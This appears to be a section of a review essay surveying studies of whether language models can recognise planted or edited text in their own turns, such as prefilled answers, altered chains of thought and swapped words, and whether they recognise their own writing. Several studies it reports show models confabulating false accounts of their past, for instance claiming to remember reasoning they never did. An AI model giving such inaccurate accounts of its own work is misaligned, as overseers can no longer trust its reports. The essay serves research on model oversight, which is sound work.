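### Choices that nobody wrote down

Removing the letter too leaves the model with no record of a choice, as in Shkolnikov's secret-choice game. There, the experimenter's software wrote both the "DONE" and the answers to the yes-or-no questions that followed, so no run of a given game could contain a secret of its own.

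The spread of the models' answers over the ten options shows that they had no firm favourite either. This matters because a model can be perfectly consistent without remembering anything. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) reports that 38 of 43 versions of language models returned 7 most often when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10. A model that always returns 7 will give the same "secret" number every time someone replays the game, by working out its choice again.

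In the version with a stated choice, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." When the models had to give the number listed at that position, both did so in all 160 cases, reporting as their own a choice they had never made. They read the record correctly every time but never rejected the misattribution. However, they had no means of rejecting it, and the game encouraged them to play along.

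The game also casts doubt on an earlier result by Luo and colleagues, who interrupted guessing games at several points to ask models for their secret. The answer changed, which they interpreted as a drifting internal belief. Shkolnikov found the same drift when no choice existed, with answers such as 3, then 7, then 1, then 8, but the answers stayed the same when the text contained a choice. A new answer to each question is a simpler explanation for the drift than a changing belief. The models likewise gave reasons for whichever option had already appeared in the conversation.

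*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* tests choices that a model hasn't written down, in a more natural setting. The model hosts a game of Hangman, so it has to choose a secret word and tell the player which letters are in it. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates. All five fitted the clues so far, and one was the revealed word. To pass, a model had to say yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four.

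Four open-weight models passed between 2% and 12% of their games when the software discarded their earlier reasoning. A model with no word in mind would do about as well. Suppose it treats the five candidates as equally likely and answers each branch independently. It says yes to the revealed word with probability 0.2 and no to each of the others with probability 0.8, so it passes with probability

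0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.08

The same models passed between 82% and 98% of games when the software kept their hidden reasoning, which let them look up the word they had noted there.

The paper also proves that no agent limited to the visible conversation can both leave more than one word possible and answer faithfully about a fixed secret. Suppose the clues so far fit both "fizz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter I. The right reply depends on which word is the secret, but the visible text is the same either way, so the agent is equally likely to say yes in both cases and can't be reliably right in both.

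Copying the conversation matters because a single game might reveal nothing. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* analyses a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number and hears how many digits are right. A host could play without choosing a number by making sure that its replies always fit at least one possible number. If it picks at random among the remaining possibilities, its games look the same as an honest host's, and in simulations the player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either. ChatGPT's voice mode, however, contradicted itself by the seventh turn in all five games. In one game, its first six replies had left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT answered that two digits were in the right place.

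Such a host could reject a claim that its secret number had been 12345 if its earlier replies had ruled that number out, but not by remembering that it had thought of a different one.

### Keeping an answer because it is one's own

A model's past choice can also influence its next answer even when nobody asks what the choice was. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models two-option questions, such as the latitude of a city, then let them answer again. Before the second answer, the model received advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, while in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx" and told the model they had done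 so.

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. When the advice disagreed, it changed 85% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

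Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size, and its preference for the visible answer disappeared. In another experiment, they tested whether the model was merely favouring text in the prompt over knowledge from training. They invented the cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, and the preference remained.

| First answer | Changed when hidden | Changed when visible |
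|---|---|---|
| Model's own, real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Model's own, invented cities | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model's confidence showed the same bias. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, after allowing for the effect of the advice. Kumaran and colleagues read confidence from the scores for the two letters, so they could measure it at the first answer without adding anything to the conversation.

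A sensible reasoner would hardly do this. The first reply contained only a letter, with no argument the model could have forgotten, and the model could recompute whatever had led to it by reading the question again. Its own "A" therefore told it almost nothing new. Another model's "A" would have been more informative. Suppose the model is 75% sure of A, and a second model, which is right 75% of the time and makes independent errors, also picks A. The probability that A is right rises to

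(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9

Two models trained on similar text will share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller, but it should still exceed the gain from rereading one's own letter.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence behind it, as a person's own action does in Fleming and Daw's account of confidence (Fleming co-wrote both papers). This account fits a model less well, because a model can run the whole question through the same network again and needs no proxy. The researchers also propose a drive to be consistent with itself, which describes the model's behaviour better but doesn't yet explain it. A model could have learned this habit from human writing, where people often stand by what they said.

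None of this requires the model to recognise its own answer, because the prompt told it whose answer it was. In the experiment with another model's answer, changing the attribution changed the behaviour, so the model was using the label. A further experiment doesn't require recognition either. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers then replaced its first answer with the wrong one, leaving it in the model's own turn. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. That rules out blind copying, which was the purpose of the test. But the model could correct the planted answer by seeing that a number such as 37 is odd, without noticing that the answer wasn't its own.

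When its first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the model changed its unsure answers more often than its confident ones. A model with no record of its first answer should do the same if it works the choice out again.

### Newer models and a false history

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reports the closest test on newer models, using moral dilemmas without a correct answer. Eight models first rated each of 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate request, the researchers presented the dilemma again with a sentence such as "Note that your previous answer was 2", always naming a rating other than the model's favourite. The model couldn't check this claim because the new request didn't include its earlier answer. A model counted as committed if it now gave the planted rating a higher probability than its original favourite.

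Older models mostly followed the false history. GPT-4o committed to the planted rating in 91% of cases when the rating was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 80%, 61% and 49%. Attributing the rating to the model also worked better than suggesting that "some people" found it reasonable, which moved GPT-4o in only 29% of cases.

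The effect was much smaller in newer models. When the models were told that the planted rating was their previous answer, GPT-5.4 committed to it in 12% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. They were still more likely to commit to a rating when told it was their own than when told it was another AI's, but the gap was five percentage points for GPT-5.4, compared with 74 for GPT-4o.

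The models had no record of their original ratings, which came from separate requests, so better self-monitoring cannot explain the decline. The newer models must have relied more on their present view of the dilemma or given less weight to the prompt's claims about them. Wang and Koch link the decline to developers' efforts to reduce flattery, which seems plausible.

Wang and Koch also varied the wording and found that "your" mattered more than "Note that". In Qwen-3.7-Max, a prompt with "your" but without "Note that" produced commitment in 35.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a prompt with neither. GPT-4o reached its high rate only with both phrases. The effect of "your" agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' result that an answer influences a model more when the prompt attributes it to that model.

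The researchers then argued for the model's original rating in another request. Seven of the models kept the planted rating in 26% to 47% of the cases in which they had committed to it, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. Wang and Koch compare this to how people defend positions they have committed to. However, the new request repeated the false claim about the model's previous answer and included nothing from the request in which the model had adopted the planted rating, so the claim may just have misled the model a second time.

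Telling a model that an answer is its own also seems to have little effect when the model can check the answer. Across 40 model versions, Satla and Nagaraj found that the same text scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when they credited it to the model itself rather than to another. In a related test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer the researchers had kept, regardless of its label.

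### What a planted answer leaves behind

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) looked inside models to find how an answer in the model's own turn affects its next answer. Armstrong asked 22 open-weight models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, as "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in the other, and measured how much this shifted the second answer. The two copies differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer.

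Subtracting the activations at "No" from those at "Yes" gives a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the model's internal numbers. Armstrong averaged this direction over many questions and removed it from the activations across a band of layers. At most 17% of the first answer's influence remained in any model, whereas removing a random direction left most of it intact. The model's later answers therefore depend on an internal trace left by the planted answer.

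The trace is probably not a memory of having answered yes. In one version of Qwen3-4B, a first "Yes" pushed the second answer towards "Yes" in 12% of pairs when the instructions described an opinion survey, and in 81% when they described a helpful assistant. In two other small Qwen3 models, removing the direction reversed more than a third of their answers to single questions, where there was no earlier answer to remember. The direction seems to carry part of a general tendency towards yes or no.

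Armstrong wrote every first answer, so the trace formed whether or not the model would have given that answer itself. Armstrong notes that answers the model generates might leave a different trace. Such a difference would give a model some evidence when the text in its own turn is not what it would have written.

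## Models whose earlier text was replaced or edited

Armstrong planted answers in the models' turns but never asked the models whether they had given those answers. Other researchers have asked models this question after changing anything from a single word to a whole reply.

Noticing that its earlier text was changed is harder for a model than rejecting a user's false claim about an intact record. The record is false, like the wrong photograph in the card trick, so the model can object only on the basis of something odd in the text, what it would choose now, or its states from before the change.

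### Planting an everyday preference

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted opinions about matters of taste in the models' own turns. They avoided serious subjects because a model that finds a plan to take over the world in its own turn may object to the plan without detecting that someone else wrote it. GPT-5 produced 1,527 questions such as "indie games or blockbuster games?", each in seven wordings. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if the model picked the same option all seven times. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 to 673 for each of seven other models.

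The planted text was the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. Planted reasoning and openings broke off mid-sentence, and the model continued from there. Outsiders can't write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so for Claude the planted reasoning was visible text after a tag that opens a thinking block. Some of the planted text argued for the option the model preferred, and some for the option it didn't.

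After the model had finished writing, the researchers told it that someone might have inserted some of its text, and asked whether all of it was genuine. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. Answering "not me" about inserted text counts as detection. Separately, GPT-5 judged whether the model's final position departed from the inserted one. Wang and colleagues call such a departure "resistance", but "reversion" is safer because it doesn't suggest that the model noticed the insertion. A model can return to indie games simply because it prefers them, and it can also recognise inserted text and go along with it.

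### A third of the plants and no false alarms

When the plants argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 detected 34% of planted reasoning, 35% of planted openings and 9% of planted earlier answers. It never said "not me" about text it had really produced. Both figures are necessary, because a model that always said "not me" would detect every plant. Balanced accuracy combines them by giving planted and untouched text equal weight:

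balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of plants called "not me" + share of untouched text called "me")

This is (0.35 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.675, or about 68%, for planted openings and about 55% for planted earlier answers. Guessing or always giving the same answer would score 50%.

Opus 4.5 scored 68%. It missed about two-thirds of the planted text but never flagged untouched text. A model that caught 68% of the planted text and wrongly flagged 32% of the untouched text would get the same score, but if half the text were planted, about a third of its flags would be wrong.

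Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a better detector. It caught 89% of planted reasoning and 66% of planted openings, and its false-alarm rate never went above 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing. Each model had its own set of questions, so these comparisons are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the questions alone.

### Going back without noticing

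In Opus 4.5, detection and reversion often came apart. The second and third columns of figures give shares of all plants.

| Where the plant was | Detected | Detected, but kept the planted preference | Reverted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all the models, places and directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and reversion was 0.08, so how often a model reverts in a condition barely predicts how well it detects plants there. Within conditions, however, detection and reversion are linked. If we take Opus's detection rate for planted reasoning as 35%, it detected the plant and reverted in about 24% of cases, and missed the plant but still reverted in about 25%. It therefore reverted from 69% (24/35) of the plants it detected and 38% (25/65) of those it missed.

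Detecting the tampering may have caused some of those reversions, or reverting may have helped the model detect the tampering. The researchers asked about tampering last, when the model could already see that it had changed sides. In one case, Opus noted a direct contradiction between the reasoning in its turn, which leaned towards saltwater, and its answer, which was "Freshwater", but anyone reading the transcript could have noticed this too.

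When Opus returned to its original preference without detecting a planted answer, it sometimes explained why it had given that answer. In one case, the researchers planted an earlier answer in favour of open-plan offices. When asked for a final choice, Opus picked a private nook and added, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." Opus had never given that first answer, and had picked the nook in all seven earlier requests. This resembles how people justify a swapped photograph, except that Opus returned to its real preference while accepting a false account of its past.

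The gap was wider on more serious questions. On 331 items about ethics and AI behaviour, Opus reverted in 87% of cases with contrary reasoning, compared with 49% on matters of taste, and its balanced accuracy was 53% rather than 67%. When Opus objected, it either blamed the question or treated the planted text as its own mistake. For example, after a planted answer that it was wrong to wake a niece for school, Opus said that waking her was fine and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

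### What style gives away

In the tests described so far, the tested model had written the plants itself, in a separate request that told it to argue for a given option. Wang and colleagues also had other models reword the plants while keeping the arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a 10% chance of detection to 34%. Contradicting the model's preference had a much smaller effect for the Claude models, multiplying the odds by about 1.7 to 1.8. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewording made no difference to the detection rate, but contradicting its preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

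Reversion depended instead on whether the planted opinion contradicted the model's own. Contrary opinions multiplied the odds of reversion by between 6.5 and 32, depending on the model, while rewording had small and inconsistent effects. Part of the effect of opinion is unavoidable, because a model that reliably prefers herbs cannot revert to them when the planted text already recommends them.

The researchers then gave each model five of its own answers to imitate when writing the planted text. Opus 4.5 detected 6% of planted reasoning and none of the planted openings or earlier answers. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for openings. The planted text still argued against the model's preference, so it conflicted with any leaning the model had formed while reading the question. If the models had been using that leaning to answer "me" or "not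 me", better imitation should have lowered detection only slightly.

Some models that were poor at detecting planted answers could still spot them when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B said "not me" to only 1% of planted answers written in capitals with rows of exclamation marks, but to 96% of those written in cutesy internet baby talk. Qwen3-coder accepted nearly everything as its own, including answers in pirate dialect.

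### When Opus has time to look

The verdicts so far came without any reasoning. When Opus 4.5 could think before answering, its balanced accuracy on contrary planted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%, and it detected 95% of these plants. A prompt that described how such plants work and which signs to look for, but still asked for an immediate answer, raised balanced accuracy to 86%. A plainer question that didn't mention tampering lowered it. For planted earlier answers, which Opus had barely detected before, balanced accuracy reached 69% to 72% with reasoning or the detailed prompt.

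Opus's thinking also shows what it cites as evidence. For planted reasoning, it mentioned structural oddities in 97% of its explanations, mainly the visible thinking tag, which it seldom writes in reply to a casual question. For planted openings, it cited style in 77% of explanations and claims that didn't suit an AI in 57%. For instance, it disowned a stated liking for chewy gummies, saying it has no experience of taste. For planted earlier answers, it cited a contradiction with the answer it gave afterwards in half of its explanations.

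Nisbett and Wilson's results are a reason not to take such explanations at face value, since Opus may cite a plausible sign that played no part in its verdict. But the effects of rewording and imitation show, independently of those explanations, that style affects the verdict. The 95% is best explained by skilled inspection of the text, using knowledge of Claude's habits. This requires no memory of writing the text, and another model with the same knowledge could do it.

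A warning given before Opus started writing increased detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and reversion by 17 to 45. The warning also increased how often Opus departed from its own position after a genuine earlier answer, from 1% to 12% of cases.

### Hidden tags and successful work

Longer transcripts contain more clues, some of them misleading. Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs, do other tasks with tools, and chat with simulated users. They then showed each transcript to a model and asked whether it had written the assistant's messages.

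Some models were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and the test had passed. It answered "me" and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." It had no such memory, and everything it went on to describe was in the transcript. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than those in the preference test, made the opposite error on coding transcripts. It denied doing nearly all of the other models' work, but also most of its own successful work.

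The software that ran these tests also accidentally left a clue by adding a tag with a long string of characters when it reloaded messages from GPT-5.2. The tested model could see the tag, but people using the ordinary transcript viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 correctly said that it hadn't written one such transcript and gave the tag as a reason. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, the rate was 8.5 points lower with the tags, though that comparison used only 47 transcripts.

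The wording of the question also mattered. On coding transcripts, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% with one wording and 52% with another that asked it to reason first, even though reasoning had helped it a lot with planted preferences. Such different results on the same transcripts would be strange if a stored trace of authorship were driving the answers.

High detection rates can also be uninterpretable without a false-alarm rate. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of invented transcripts in which an AI agent behaved badly. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus had really behaved that way, so they could not tell whether it would have disowned those too.

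### Remarks without a question

Wang and colleagues also tested 14 models on 198 existing conversations, in which they either left one assistant message alone or replaced it with one from another source. When they simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its replies. Some of the same researchers had reached a similar view in an informal post, *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), which describes the ability to notice tampering as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

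When the researchers instead asked for the probability that a message was foreign, Opus 4.6 did best. It gave a replaced message a higher probability than an original one in about 80% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 66% and GPT-4o 43%. However, the original messages came from public datasets, so the tested model hadn't written them either. The task was to spot a message from a different source in someone else's conversation, so a good score isn't evidence that a model recognises its own past.

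Information on later models is mostly about reversion. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. This means that it goes along with planted text more readily, but doesn't show whether it can tell that the text is planted.

### Why stable preferences can't reveal a trace

By keeping only questions with seven matching answers, Wang and colleagues made reversion easy to measure, since they knew what each model would otherwise have said. But the same filter removes the close choices that would best reveal a stored trace. If a model picks A with probability p, its chance of passing is

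p⁷ + (1 − p)⁷

For a 60/40 choice this is 3%, and for a 99/1 choice it is 93%. A model that always prefers indie games can disown an answer that favours blockbusters by working out the choice again. On a 99/1 choice, that method would catch every planted answer that goes against the model's usual choice and wrongly flag 1% of genuine answers, for a balanced accuracy of 99.5%.

A model with no stored trace could therefore detect every plant on this benchmark. The scores also suggest that most models hardly used the easy method when they answered at once. Opus 4.5 missed about two-thirds of the contrary plants that it could have rejected by consulting its present preference. When the researchers added back questions it had answered less consistently, its reversion rate rose steeply with the consistency of its preference, but its detection rate stayed flat. Its present preference seems to affect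 what it says next about games or gardens but to have little influence on whether it claims the earlier text.

The models also had no original answer to remember, because in a planted trial the model had made no choice in that conversation before the planted text appeared. At most, it had formed a leaning while reading the question. To test for a trace of a choice's outcome, researchers would have to let the model make a close choice, swap the result, and somehow keep the states that the real choice had produced.

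### Edits to a chain of thought

A stable taste helps less when the planted text is a page of reasoning about chemistry. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on difficult questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. They took a chain of thought the model had produced and altered it in one of six ways: inserting an irrelevant step, deleting one step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing everything, or putting in another model's reasoning about the same question.

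To measure detection, the researchers altered half of the reasoning chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They told the models that someone might have changed their reasoning. In one version, the model received the complete chain and had to report in its final answer whether it had been altered. In another, it received the first half and had to mention any change as it continued reasoning.

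Accuracy was mostly a little above 50%, and the difference could often have been chance. On the science questions and the mixed set, most results were not reliably better than guessing even when the chain's entire second half was missing. Models found it about as hard to detect that the whole chain had been replaced with another model's work. Judging during the reasoning was usually no easier than judging afterwards. Models performed at chance when they were not warned that changes were possible.

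Napa and colleagues then gave each model chains that a different model had written, again with and without changes. A model with special knowledge of its own reasoning should do better on its own chains. None did so reliably, and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored somewhat higher on the other models' chains. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models relied on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. That is the most natural explanation, although the mixed set had only 200 questions, so a real advantage of several points could have gone unnoticed.

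In a separate test, every chain contained a change and the model had to say where. The models were right only a few percent of the time when a step was paraphrased or missing. Random guessing in a 50-step chain would be right 2% of the time, so this is close to chance. They did far better with an irrelevant step, which stands out to any reader. GPT-OSS located it in 42.5% of cases and Qwen in 89.5%. When the researchers inserted a step that was on topic but didn't follow from the others, accuracy at detecting a change during reasoning fell well below chance.

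Some models that Wang and colleagues tested on existing conversations also detected that something was wrong but did not accurately identify what. Opus 4.6 was the best at rating whether a message was foreign but among the worst at marking the foreign sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed certainty that a passage about software didn't belong in a conversation about a Holocaust denier, yet marked only one of the four inserted sentences.

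An informal study from November 2025 by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, had similar results. As Napa and colleagues summarise it, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but were more likely to notice an edit that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Such edits may stand out because they conflict with other things the model can read or work out. Napa and colleagues used more models, subjects and kinds of edit, and added the comparison between a model's own reasoning and another model's.

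Neither result shows that models lose track of their reasoning while they are doing it. Napa and colleagues inserted the altered chain as a prefill, so from the edit onwards the model had no states from its original reasoning to compare with the text. It was like a person reading pages in their own handwriting that they don't remember writing, who would have to look for a change of tone or a gap in the argument.

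Recovering from an edit is different from recognizing it, as with planted preferences. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers insert random characters, unrelated encyclopedia text or a made-up fact into correct reasoning and let the model continue. A model that still reaches the right answer may have solved the problem again from the question, without detecting that the inserted text came from outside.

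### Replacing "the" while the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered the text of 19 open-weight models as they answered simple factual questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Whenever a model produced the word "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, for example "scarf", before the model continued. Each model went through 100 questions with each of 100 such words, and once more with the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for widely shared false memories.

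This design gives a model a much better chance of using its own past states than a planted page does. Cetoli used greedy decoding, so the activations just before each swap determined that the next word would be "the", and later positions could still access those activations. A model that could use them might write, "I was about to say 'the', and 'scarf' appeared."

Cetoli measured how the swap affected the model's predictions with a quantity called surprise (or surprisal). If a model gave a token probability p, its surprise at that token is

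s = −ln p

A token with a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69. In all 19 models, average surprise over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in an undisturbed answer to the same question, by between 0.06 and 0.54. A rise of 0.54 multiplies the typical probability of the next token by about 0.58, which would lower a probability of 90% to about 52%.

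Cetoli interprets this as every model registering the swap internally. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that an odd word made the next words harder to predict, as it probably would in anyone's text. Cetoli didn't test the same word in a user's message or another model's answer, so we can't tell from the rise in surprise whether the models treated the word as a departure from their own output.

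The models' replies varied far more. Three judge models found that, depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, repeated themselves or fixated on the word. Some models recovered mid-sentence, as when Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and corrected it to Canberra. The rise in a model's surprise was a poor predictor of whether it mentioned the swap. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise and flagged 13% of swaps, while Qwen2.5-14B, whose rise was a third as large, flagged 46%.

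Fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that a word had been substituted, and no model's rate exceeded 1.3%. One of the replies counted, from Qwen2.5-14B, wrongly placed the substitution in the user's question.

Many replies gave an innocent explanation instead. Gemma 3 27B said it had put "scarf" in its answer to be playful. In a reply from Qwen2.5-72B, "Rowboat" followed a statement that there are 7 days in a week, and the model explained that it had meant to say "That's all!" The software replaced only "the", so the model must have been about to write "The". Its account of its intention was false, although the states that could have corrected it were still in the cache. In another of the model's replies, the software replaced "the" with "Hammock" at the start of a list that continued with Monday and Tuesday. The model decided that the word should have been "Sunday", which is what a reader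 would infer from the list.

These examples are hand-picked, but they show what the models were doing more directly than the overall rates do. The models worked out what the word should have been and presented it as what they had meant. Typists make a similar mistake when they take the blame for errors that a computer inserted. The mistake is understandable in both cases, because slips and jokes are far more common in ordinary writing than secret substitutions.

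The 0.1% rate probably understates what the models could have reported. Nobody asked them whether anything had happened, and the software kept replacing "the" in their explanations, so even a model that had identified the missing word could not have written it. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". A fairer test would stop the interference after one swap and then ask the model which word it had been about to write.

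Newer versions did no better at flagging the odd word. Among Qwen models of similar size, the rate fell from 33% for version 2.5 to 11% for version 3 and 5% for version 3.6. Gemma 3 27B flagged 13% and Gemma 4 31B flagged 9%. Cetoli couldn't test the largest models and ran the others in their default settings, so some that can reason before answering may not have done so.

### From surprise to a verdict

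*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) examined whether Llama-3.1-70B could use its surprise at planted text to recognise that the text was planted. G. and Lindsey gave the model open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and planted the words "Haggis is" at the start of its answer. The model had itself produced those words when asked to describe haggis. It was less certain of its later words when "Haggis is" followed the open request than when it followed the request about haggis. The same happened with all eight topics, but the effect was reversed in the version of the model without chat training.

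When asked afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer, the model often detected the prefill. On the five topics where short planted text reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey then kept the text unchanged but replaced the cached states of the user's open request with those of the request about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The opposite change made the model label answers it had written freely as prefilled. Swapping the states worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict.

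They also split the change into the part that overlapped with the model's internal signals for surprise and uncertainty, and the rest. The overlapping part had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. So this model produces its explicit verdict separately from its surprise signal, which fits the mismatch between surprise and flagging in Cetoli's results.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention at the user's words and compares its answer with it. If so, the stored intention would be a trace of the model's leaning, and the model's verdict would follow that trace even when the text contradicts it. But the replaced states also carry the user's request, so when the model attends to them, they may simply represent a request to describe haggis. An answer about haggis would then fit the request, while a freely chosen answer about pizza would seem to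 reply to a different question. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the model's leaning towards one food without changing its representation of the request.

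## Whether models know their own text and choices better than others do

Napa and colleagues tested models on their own reasoning and on other models' reasoning, and found that the models did not reliably do better on their own. The same comparison works for whole texts and for choices. A model and an outsider answer the same question about the model, using the same information, and the experimenter compares their scores. If the outsider does as well, privileged access isn't needed to explain the model's success.

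If the model does better, the result is harder to interpret, because the outsider may be less capable, know less about the model's behaviour, or simply have different habits. Researchers can rule out a difference in capability by having two models predict both themselves and each other. If each model predicts itself better than the other does, one model being stronger overall cannot explain both results.

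The choice of outsider also matters. In their temperature test, Song and colleagues compared a model's report on a sentence it had just written with judgments of the same sentence from a different model and from a fresh copy of the same model, which received the prompt and the sentence as someone else's. Comparing the report with the different model's judgment tests whether having the writer's habits helps. The fresh copy shares those habits but did not write the sentence, so comparing the report with its judgment tests whether having written the sentence helps. This makes the fresh copy the more useful outsider for questions about past choices.

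### Recognising one's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model two summaries and asked which was its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from a person or one of the other two models. Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from those written by people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored above 90% after training on 500 examples.

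*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) suggests a simpler explanation for such scores, which is that models pick the answer they judge best, whichever model wrote it. Ten models wrote "security questions" whose answers were supposed to help them recognise themselves. All ten answered the questions, then tried to pick out their own answers. Choosing between their two answers, Claude 3 Opus picked its own 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own only 30% of the time. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers. The pattern remained when the researchers limited the answers' length, and when they asked which answer the model preferred instead of which it had written.

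So the models seem to have picked the answer they judged best. Suppose two models, A and B, always do this, and both judge A's answer better in 80% of pairs. A will appear to recognise its own answers 80% of the time and B only 20%, although neither is recognising its own text.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to pick the author of a text from a list of all ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. On texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

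Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a text, and most usually said no. GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea", so it may have answered no even for texts it partly recognised as its own. The researchers treat accuracy below 90% as a failure, because always saying no would score 90%. But a model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others would score only 69%, even though it could tell them apart to some extent. The results from the list of names are therefore better evidence that these models rarely recognise their own writing.

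St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, show that the format of the test explains much of the disagreement between studies. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. The models saw one or two texts, placed either in the user's message or in the assistant's own turns. To account for text quality, they used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. Models identified their own text very well against lower-rated writers but did worse than chance against higher-rated ones, as Davidson and colleagues' explanation predicts. The table shows estimated accuracy against an equally rated writer, where 50% is chance.

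| What the model sees | Average model | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen 3.0 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts in the user's message | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| Two texts in the assistant's turns | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| One text in the user's message | 54% | 62% | 51% |
| One text in the assistant's turn | 52% | 54% | 52% |

Some models can therefore pick out their own text when they see it beside another's, and differences in rating don't explain this. But the test in the last row is the closest to a model looking back at its own reply, and every model scored within five percentage points of chance on it.

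Even the higher figures may overstate recognition. Arena ratings reflect people's tastes, and a model might judge its own wording better than that of an equally rated model. It would then pick its own text for its quality rather than by recognising it. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length either, and they cite an earlier study in which Llama 3 8B recognised its own text less well once the researchers evened out the lengths.

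Their training experiments also suggest that models learn to recognise a style, which need not be their own. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to claim text written by a Qwen model as its own, and it went on to do so in formats it had not trained on, much as models trained to claim their own text did. When judging answers, it also ranked Qwen's text higher than it had before the training.

### Text that a model would have written

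When a model reads a text, it computes a probability for each token, and these probabilities are a clue to whether it wrote the text. Suppose it typically gives the tokens of its own text a probability of 60%, and those of another model's text 40%. Over 20 tokens, its own text is

(0.6 / 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 3,300

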